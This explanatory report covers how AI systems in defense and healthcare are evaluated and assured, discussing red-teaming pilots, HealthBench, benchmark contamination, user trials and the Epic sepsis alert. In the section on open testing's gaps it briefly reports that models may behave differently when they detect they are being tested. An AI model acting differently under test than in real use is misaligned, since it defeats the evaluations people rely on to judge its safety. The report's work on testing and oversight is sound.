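# Evaluating and assuring AI in defense and healthcare: what is required beyond open testing

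## What assurance means where errors can kill

Artificial intelligence (AI) assurance means building justified confidence that an AI system is acceptable for a stated use. It matters most where a wrong output can kill, as in defense and healthcare. Hospitals use AI to write up consultations, summarize records and flag patients at risk. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, plan supply and pick out possible targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes, a task that had taken hours or days.

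Buyers and regulators in defense and healthcare ask for more than a good score on a public test. The general reason is that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evaluation gap."

### Evaluation and assurance

Evaluation means measuring what an AI system does, by tests, trials or observation in use. A hospital evaluates scan-reading software by comparing the software's findings with those of its radiologists. A military unit evaluates a drone detector by flying drones past the sensor and counting how many it misses.

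Assurance rests on evaluation and other evidence, such as design records, independent review and monitoring. For the scan reader, the hospital would also want to know which patients the maker's training data came from and who will monitor the error rate once the software is in use. The unit would ask who has tried to fool the detector and which weather conditions it has not yet been flown in. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) expressed the idea as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence."

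Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in that office, give a fuller definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, will do what its users intend "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle." The definition excludes only unacceptable risks because no system is free of risk. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, so a trivial error every day and a fatal one every few years require quite different evidence. Under the framework, developers should present the evidence as a structured argument, much like what British defence and the National Health Service call a safety case.

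A hospital robot shows how assurance differs from testing. In *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype built by their employer, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The robot was designed to visit patients, measure their vital signs with a camera and file the readings. Before running its main tests, the team listed hazards, and the two that stood out were that the robot might get lost and that it might measure the wrong patient. A test of the camera alone would have missed the second hazard, because even an accurate reading does harm if it is filed in another patient's record. The team redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once, and added an independent check on the robot's position. In a second review, the team identified 58 risks, examined them offline, in simulation, on the robot itself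 and with human participants, and judged them adequately controlled. It also drafted plans for managing later changes and monitoring the robot in service, but did not carry them out in the pilot.

Several other terms describe kinds of test and kinds of use. The examples are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | In a hospital | In a military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing | Testing that outsiders can join, inspect or repeat | Researchers elsewhere rerun a medical chatbot's benchmark | Outside volunteers probe a planning assistant for errors |
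| Public evaluation | An evaluation whose published method and results outsiders can check | The hospital publishes how often an alert was right and how it counted | The unit publishes its trial of software that predicts engine faults |
| Private evaluation | An evaluation that keeps its test items, its results or both from the public | Staff test a note-taking tool on records they may not share | Testers score a drone detector on classified recordings |
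| Private deployment | Use by chosen users only, in a controlled setting | One ward uses a dosing aid under supervision | One headquarters runs an assistant on a classified network |
| Risk tier | A category, based on how independently a system acts and how bad an error would be, that fixes how much evidence it needs and whose approval | An appointment scheduler sits low, a dosing aid high | A supply planner sits low, a weapon that selects targets high |
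| Red-teaming | Deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses | Nurses give a chatbot misleading symptoms | Specialists disguise a truck to fool an image classifier |
| Contamination | The presence of test items in a model's training data, which inflates its score | A chatbot's training text included the exam questions | A classifier's training set included the test photographs |

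Risk tiers take many forms. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has proposed a grid for generative AI.

### Two choices that people run together

"Public" and "private" can describe either the testing of a system or its use, and people often confuse the two, although they are independent choices. Making an evaluation public or private determines what outsiders may learn about the test, while opening or restricting a deployment determines who may use the system and therefore whom it can hurt.

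| | Open deployment | Confined deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Public evaluation** | A chatbot that anyone can use, with published scores on a public benchmark | The prototype robot that Robbins and colleagues describe, which MITRE tried out only in a pilot |
| **Private evaluation** | A model on general sale that its developer enters in a government test on withheld data | A targeting aid that testers score against classified threats and that runs only on a classified network |

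The robot example doesn't quite fit its cell, because the published account is a summary and outsiders could not rerun the tests from it.

A private evaluation can keep only the test questions secret, or the scores as well. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, runs a program in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data held in a sealed environment to guard against contamination. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If the scores are secret too, the people who depend on a system have to take the tester's word for how well it works. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists taxpayers, few of whom will ever read a classified test report, and international allies among those who need justified confidence in military AI.

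Limiting where a system is deployed limits how many people an undiscovered failure can affect. Keeping a test secret doesn't provide that protection if the product is then sold everywhere. Similarly, a careful trial on one ward doesn't help other hospitals if the results aren't shared. A system's risk tier can affect both how widely it is deployed and how widely its test information is shared, but a higher tier need not mean tighter limits on both.

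### Why the stakes are higher

The clearest difference from ordinary software is that the harm may be irreversible, as when a missile strikes the wrong building or a patient receives a fatal dose. By contrast, a company can apologize and pay if its customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy, an example given in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute.

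The people at risk usually have not chosen the system either. Kapusta and colleagues include people "subjected to" a system among those who need confidence in it. In war these can be civilians, and in a hospital they are patients who may not know that software ranked their case. They can become test subjects without knowing it. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

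Both sectors commonly address such worries by keeping a person in charge of the final decision, but this safeguard is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real tool performs.

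Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing the chatbot's general accuracy along with a reliability rating for each case raised scores by 7.6 points. Testing therefore needs to cover how the advice is presented on screen.

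There is less evidence from soldiers, but it is somewhat more encouraging. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were answering a survey for course credit, so these results may not hold for officers in combat.

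People can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

Defense systems face opponents who want them to fail, a problem medicine mostly lacks, although hospitals also have to worry about hackers. Kapusta and colleagues describe enemies who might corrupt training data or craft inputs that deceive a model in the field. In their hypothetical example, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts without realizing that a specially designed patch in front of its camera could trigger a dangerous maneuver.

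Confidentiality makes AI systems harder to test in both sectors. The most realistic test material is patient records in healthcare and classified data in defense, and most outside testers are not allowed to see either. Singapore AISI notes that evaluators in sensitive sectors may need arrangements on the operator's premises and should anonymize data early.

It can also be hard to find out whether the system was right. Tobey and colleagues cite a 2025 summit report in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured because measuring them is very hard or no rule requires it. If a patient recovers after an alert, the alert may have helped, or the patient may have been recovering anyway. After a strike, the people who could say whether the target was correct may be dead or behind enemy lines.

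### What open testing offers, and its five gaps

Open testing is still necessary because it lets many people look for faults, including faults in the test itself. Tobey and colleagues describe a Microsoft Research study of six leading models that had scored well on medical benchmarks involving images. The models often still answered correctly after the researchers removed the images, which suggests that the high scores reflected something other than reading scans. A shared test also makes products comparable. When South Korean researchers ran 11 models through PatientSafeBench, a benchmark for chatbots that talk to patients, no model met their safety criteria, and models built for medicine did worse than general-purpose ones. A hospital would have had trouble learning this from vendors' brochures. Publishing results also puts pressure on vendors, who would otherwise choose which failures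 to mention.

Still, open testing leaves five gaps: the real users, the real setting, rare failures, secret threats, and change after release.

The people who write benchmark questions are seldom the people who will use the system. Their questions are complete and well phrased, but a frightened patient leaves things out and a tired operator may accept whatever appears on the screen. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to vary the users and the phrasing, and to test a medical documentation tool on summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions.

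Real settings add software and routines that public tests leave out, so a model that tops a leaderboard may fail once a developer connects it to local data, filters and a multi-step task. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building assessments around an organization's own goals, starts from a similar concern. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

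The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to detect. A system that fails once in every 100 uses has just under a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 299) of passing 299 independent trials without a failure, so a clean result of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses would pass 520 such trials, the number of requests in the well-known public set of harmful requests AdvBench, about 59% of the time. From such calculations, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that existing benchmarks can certify the absence of common harms but are orders of magnitude too small to do so for rare, catastrophic ones.

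A more discriminating test can provide as much evidence as a much longer one. Kaur considers a red-teaming method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed attack of this kind is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that reveal no harm, when the test is for a one-in-1,000 harm. The percentages are hypothetical, and the actual rates are hard to determine in practice.

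An open test cannot include secret threats. If a military knows how an enemy plans to jam or deceive its sensors, it cannot put that knowledge in a public benchmark without revealing to the enemy that it knows.

A test score applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the conditions it was tested in. Either can change after release, such as when a vendor updates the model, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a military unit moves from forest to desert. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make any declaration of assurance depend on checks that are repeated at intervals or whenever something important changes.

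## Open tests of medical chatbots: a military red-teaming exercise, a public benchmark and a trial with ordinary users

A medical chatbot is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that answers health questions or works on clinical records. Outsiders can test one far more easily than a missile or a hospital's alarm system, because they often need only an internet connection. Since the start of 2025, the Pentagon has reported on an exercise in which military clinicians looked for faults in chatbots, OpenAI has published a large set of graded health conversations, and researchers led from Oxford have reported on a trial of whether chatbots help members of the public. All three are open tests in some sense, but they measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

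### The Pentagon's red-teaming pilot

On January 2, 2025, the CDAO announced the results of a pilot run with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services compared three popular models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional patients to avoid exposing real records. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, the participants reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

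A tester can check a model's summary against the original notes, and the worst error is often an omission, such as a penicillin allergy. Medical advice has no source text to check against, so the tester has to know the right answer. Clinicians are good recruits for this work because they can spot a plausible but dangerous dose.

The 800 findings don't measure how often the models fail, because the Pentagon's announcement didn't give the number of exchanges. That would be one finding for every five exchanges if the participants held 4,000, but one for every hundred if they held 80,000. The total may also include many reports of the same fault, and may count a clumsy phrase the same as a fatal dose. Even if the number of exchanges were known, a clinic shouldn't expect the same failure rate, since the participants were trying to make the models fail.

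Kaur's method of weighing attacks as evidence would not help here either. It requires the attackers' success rates against safe and unsafe systems, and the Pentagon has published neither rate for this pilot.

The exercise was crowdsourced, but it was closer to a private evaluation than a public one. The organizers invited Military Health System staff who had expressed interest, so the testers came from outside the companies that built the models, but the public could not join. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the organizers masked the models' identities to prevent bias. That makes sense during a test, since a clinician who dislikes one company might push its model harder. But the department also declined to name the models afterwards, so a hospital cannot tell whether the product it uses was among them. The department released none of the findings except the headline count and a remark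 about demographic bias.

Turning a finding into a measurement requires a repeatable test. Suppose a participant noticed that a model gave less urgent advice about chest pain when the patient was a woman. Testers could write 100 cases, each with a male and a female version that are otherwise identical, and count how often the advice differs. They could then compare that rate between models and over time.

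In an announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the Pentagon said that the work would lead to benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. It was also preparing a playbook so that other parts of the military could run similar exercises. The announcement followed an earlier red-teaming exercise in spring 2024, which had offered a cash bounty.

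The department does not appear to have published the datasets since. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urges the CDAO to set up a benchmarking repository and to go beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations." This suggests that the pilot's test sets were not yet in routine use across the department when the memo was written. Keeping them private would guard against contamination, but the department could still say whether it uses them and how products score.

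The public record supports fairly modest conclusions from the pilot. Clinicians found many ways in which popular models might go wrong in military medicine, and the Pentagon obtained material for building tests. Matthew Johnson, the pilot's lead at the CDAO, made a similar claim in a statement that Perez quotes in the trade publication MeriTalk. He called the program a "pathfinder" for generating test data and trying out remedies, at a time when the military was still only experimenting with such tools. The announcement does not certify any of the three models as fit for use.

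### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is much more open. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it consists of 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 medical specialties, and that the company prepared them with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The conversations are simulated. Language models generated some, and others came from people trying to get a model to make mistakes. Each one ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply.

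OpenAI grades the reply with a rubric, a checklist that physicians wrote for that conversation. The news site TechRound reports a total of 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. A reply can earn up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or lose points if the criterion describes something harmful. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

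In an invented case, a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since dinner an hour ago and asks whether he should take a second antacid.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs such as sweating or breathlessness | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that heart trouble can feel like heartburn | +4 | Met | Met |
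| Suggests waiting to see whether the antacid works | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | **out of 20** | **14, or 0.70** | **2, or 0.10** |

The rubric puts the answers in the right order here. But if Answer B had left out the suggestion to wait, it would have scored 0.50 without telling the man to call an ambulance. Whether a score reflects danger therefore depends heavily on the weights the physicians chose.

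Averaging can hide failures too. A model that scores 0.90 on 95 routine questions and zero on five emergencies averages 0.855, slightly better than a model that scores 0.85 on all 100. This is a concern with HealthBench. According to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

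A model's score depends as much on the choice of conversations as on the grading. OpenAI also released a "Hard" set of 1,000 difficult cases and a "Consensus" set that uses only criteria on which several physicians agreed. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full benchmark, 31.6% on the Hard set and 92.8% on the Consensus set. The older GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark and zero on the Hard set. A buyer would need to know which version a score came from, because a vendor could truthfully advertise that o3 scored 93% on a physician-validated health benchmark.

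In 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor to HealthBench, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), based on work that doctors bring to ChatGPT. Physicians wrote the conversations, and about a third of the examples are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The developers chose 525 cases from a pool of 15,079, favoring ones that recent OpenAI models had done poorly on. The best system at launch, GPT-5.4 inside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59. This score isn't comparable with o3's nearly identical one on the original benchmark, because the new cases are harder. The system also scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time, access to the web and a specialty that matched the question.

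Newer models have continued the trend. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to use, performs about as well as the company's frontier models on a combination of health tests. In a comparison covering 3,500 responses, a panel of physicians also rated the model's replies above those that other physicians had written without AI. This is good evidence that current models write better answers to typed health questions than a doctor typically would, but weaker evidence about medical care, where a doctor would normally examine the patient and keep asking questions.

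In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who works on another set of medical tests, praised the benchmark's physician-written rubrics and its breakdown of errors by theme. The obvious weakness is that OpenAI developed the benchmark, supplied the grading model, used the results to improve its products and then reported how well those products did. Publishing the test makes up for some of this, because a hospital or a rival can rerun it with a different grader. HealthBench is well suited to comparing two models on the same conversations or checking that an update has not made a model worse, but it cannot measure what a user does after reading the reply.

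### Saturation and contamination

HealthBench was created partly because older medical benchmarks, most of which use multiple-choice exam questions, had become too easy for the best models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four public sets. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best models scored 94.7%, compared with 87.0% for human experts. The best score in 2022 was 60.2%. The four leading models scored so close together that the test could not distinguish between them, which is known as saturation.

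The other sets were not saturated in the same way. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best models reached 83.8%, below the experts' 90.0%. On a set about research abstracts, the top score has barely changed since 2023. But 47% of all the questions were so easy that all 12 models in the main comparison got them right. Those questions add to every model's score but don't help a buyer choose between models.

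The multiple-choice format also inflates the models' scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from three of the sets and had the 12 models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models built for medicine lost the most. Some of the drop may occur because a question written around four options can have several defensible answers without them. The lower figure is probably still the more relevant one, since patients do not come with a list of answers to choose from.

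A model may also score highly because it memorized the questions during training. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's training data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect evidence. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, so a successful reconstruction does not prove that the model saw the question in training.

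The models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. Easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct. But each model correctly answered many questions it could not reconstruct, between 56% and 71% of the total. So contamination probably inflates these scores somewhat, but it does not explain most of them.

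Other fields have had worse contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites research that found contamination of up to 91.8% across popular multilingual benchmarks. According to the paper, the problem is hard to avoid because people copy a new benchmark into repositories, forums and derivative datasets soon after its release, and developers then collect those pages as training text. Even benchmarks with restricted access can leak this way.

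HealthBench is exposed to the same process because OpenAI put its test data and grading methods on the code-sharing site GitHub, as The Decoder notes. A rubric is harder to memorize than a multiple-choice answer, but a developer could train a model to satisfy the published criteria. The Indian exam benchmark's team keeps the answers to its official test set private and scores submissions itself, much as government testers do with withheld data. This means outsiders cannot check the marking. The FDA has its own objections to relying on public benchmarks.

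### What happened when ordinary people used the chatbots

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that, unlike the tests above, included people who were worried, had no medical training and had to decide what to do. The trial appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to resemble the adult population of the United Kingdom.

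Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to see a family doctor or go to a hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four arms. Participants in three arms used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and those in the fourth used whatever they would normally rely on, such as a search engine or their own judgment.

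The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The results differed greatly from those of people using the models, according to figures in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | About 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 44% |

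In the trial with ordinary users, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. This is the most important result for anyone considering deploying such a tool. Neither the Pentagon's pilot nor HealthBench could have shown it, because neither compared people with and without the tool.

Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." That fits the table's first column, identifying the condition, better than its second, choosing what to do. Accuracy in identifying the condition was about 60 percentage points lower when people used the models than when the models worked alone. Accuracy in choosing what to do fell by only about 12 points, but the models alone were already wrong more than four times in ten. A perfect interface would have solved the first problem and left much of the second,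 which arguably matters more to a sick person at home.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why people did so badly. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading answers, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). Bean and colleagues add that slight changes in wording led to very different answers. Replies also tended to mix good and bad suggestions, which users could not tell apart. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that some users misunderstood or ignored the advice.

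The first of these problems arises because a patient's own account is less tidy than a test case, a difference that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the "preformulation gap." In an ordinary consultation, it is the doctor's job to close that gap by asking, for example, when a headache began, whether it came on suddenly and whether the neck is stiff. The patient doesn't need to know why these details matter.

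The trial also has limits. The participants were healthy volunteers acting out a written scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The ten scenarios cover only a small part of medicine. The trial supports only the finding that, in these situations, these three models did not help British adults make better decisions than they would have made anyway.

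### Whether newer models close the gap

All three models in the Oxford trial date from spring 2024 and are now far behind newer ones. GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench, little more than half of what o3 scored a year later, and models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is less likely than its older models or physicians to fail to ask for context it needs. If models now ask for the information that users did not know to give, the gap should shrink.

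That expectation is reasonable, but no published trial appears to have tested it by repeating the Oxford design with current models and a group without AI. The closest large study is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which researchers offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Participants used either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of an agent designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Those with the agent more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated its conversations as more complete. Since everyone had a chatbot, the study cannot show whether using one is better than using none. Feeling prepared is also a more subjective outcome than correctly choosing between going to hospital and resting at home. A registered trial listed by Syfrah would come closer because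 it compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, but no results seem to be available yet.

Other studies from 2026 tested newer models without human users, and their results depend heavily on the test used. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a consumer service that OpenAI had launched in January. They found that it under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 tests (51.6%), advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The 64 tests were based on four emergency cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender.

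Because the researchers had released their cases, others could check the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the basic version of all 60 cases with six newer models, though they had no access to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergencies, the newer models under-triaged 17% of the time when, as in the original test, they had to pick a letter from A to D. They under-triaged 50% of the time when they received the same cases in a patient's words and answered freely, and 21% when they received the patient's wording but had to pick a letter.

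In every failure behind the 50% figure for free answers, the model had told the patient to get care the same day, and the graders had classified that as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now." Many answers also depended on something the patient was supposed to check first, which a single-message test cannot follow up. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could use its own words.

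Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that anyone making a safety claim should report how the result changes with wording, answer format and grading. Their results cast doubt on 51.6% as a general failure rate for chatbots but don't show that the newer models are safe. Another 2026 comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three under-triaged some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

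### The case for cheap tests

Tests without human participants are also worth running. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 in model fees to put all 3,076 exam questions to 12 models, and another $18.85 for the version without answer options. At that price, a hospital can test every product on its shortlist and repeat the tests after every update. There is no reason to expose 1,300 trial participants to a model that misses obvious emergencies in a test costing a few dollars.

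Open tests are also easier to correct. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could challenge the 51.6% figure within months because the original cases were public, but nobody outside the Pentagon can challenge the 800 findings that way. Red-teaming can also start before a product has any users, when faults are easiest to fix. A clinician who notices that a summary has dropped an allergy may save a patient, even if no one knows how often the fault occurs.

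A chatbot can pass these tests without being useful to patients. As a shortcut to testing usefulness, developers have had software play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tried this too, and found that simulated conversations did not predict how real users would fare. They therefore argue that developers should test chatbots with real users before release, as drug companies do with new medicines.

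The best objection to that proposal is that trials are too slow. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but OpenAI replaced the free version of ChatGPT in March 2026 and again in May, while the Oxford team's results reached a journal almost two years after the models it tested came out. By the time a trial that long is published, people will have stopped using the product it tested. One solution would be to rerun the trial with each major model, keeping the scenarios, recruitment and control group fixed. The Oxford trial is fairly well suited to this because it took place online, used only ten scenarios and did not require anyone to be ill. However, the scenarios would have to stay out of training data, so even this public kind of test would need some private material.

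## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Doctors can miss it because the first signs, such as a fast pulse or mild confusion, have many other causes. Hospitals therefore want software that monitors every patient's record and alerts staff to possible sepsis. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in healthcare.

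### An alert that came with the record system

Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts about a patient by fixed weights and combines them into an estimate of risk. The facts come from the patient's record and include whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The software recalculates this risk score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert.

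Epic released the model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Three years later, 170 customers that together ran hundreds of hospitals were using it, and no independent team had published a test of it. The model was part of the record system, so a hospital could switch it on without buying a separate product.

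The FDA did not review the sepsis model as a medical device before hospitals used it. The most likely reason is that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. A vendor could argue that a sepsis score qualified because a doctor or nurse still decided what to do. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treats software that raises sepsis alarms as a device, but by then hospitals had been using the model for years. Many other medical AI tools also fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to the *JAMA* summit report that Tobey and colleagues cite.

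### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the alert in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In an external validation, someone other than a system's maker tests it on data from places and people not used to build it. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

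The researchers first measured how well the model ranked patients. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan team got 0.63, while Epic's documents and studies involving the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

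At the hospital's own alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

An alert is also of little use if the doctor has already acted. Of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model identified, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

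### Why most of the alerts were false

The low share of correct alerts follows from three numbers. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Of all patients, 6.6% had sepsis before rounding (the prevalence). For 1,000 hospital stays, these rates give the following counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
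| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| **Total** | **66** | **934** | **1,000** |

The positive predictive value, or the chance that an alert is correct, is 22 out of 181, or 12%. The general formula is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Most of the alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to one. Even if the model caught all 66 cases but still flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, 71% of its alerts would be false. For half the alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to almost 98%.

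A patient without an alert had a 95% chance of not having sepsis. This was one of the model's better figures, but it is less impressive given that a patient picked at random already had a 93% chance.

An alert can be useful despite false alarms. A nurse might reasonably check eight patients to find one with a deadly condition, and many useful screening tests have similar odds. The bigger problem at Michigan was that the alert missed two-thirds of the cases even with this many false alarms.

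The share of alerts that are correct depends on prevalence, which differs between hospitals. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 4% of alerts would be correct on a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, and about 33% where 20% do. But a hospital can't work out its own share by changing only the prevalence in the formula, because sensitivity and specificity change too. The first version ranked patients less accurately at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

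### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan analysis had left out the tuning that should come before real use. It said the hospital's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch as many possible cases as it could. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and the vendor's figures, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

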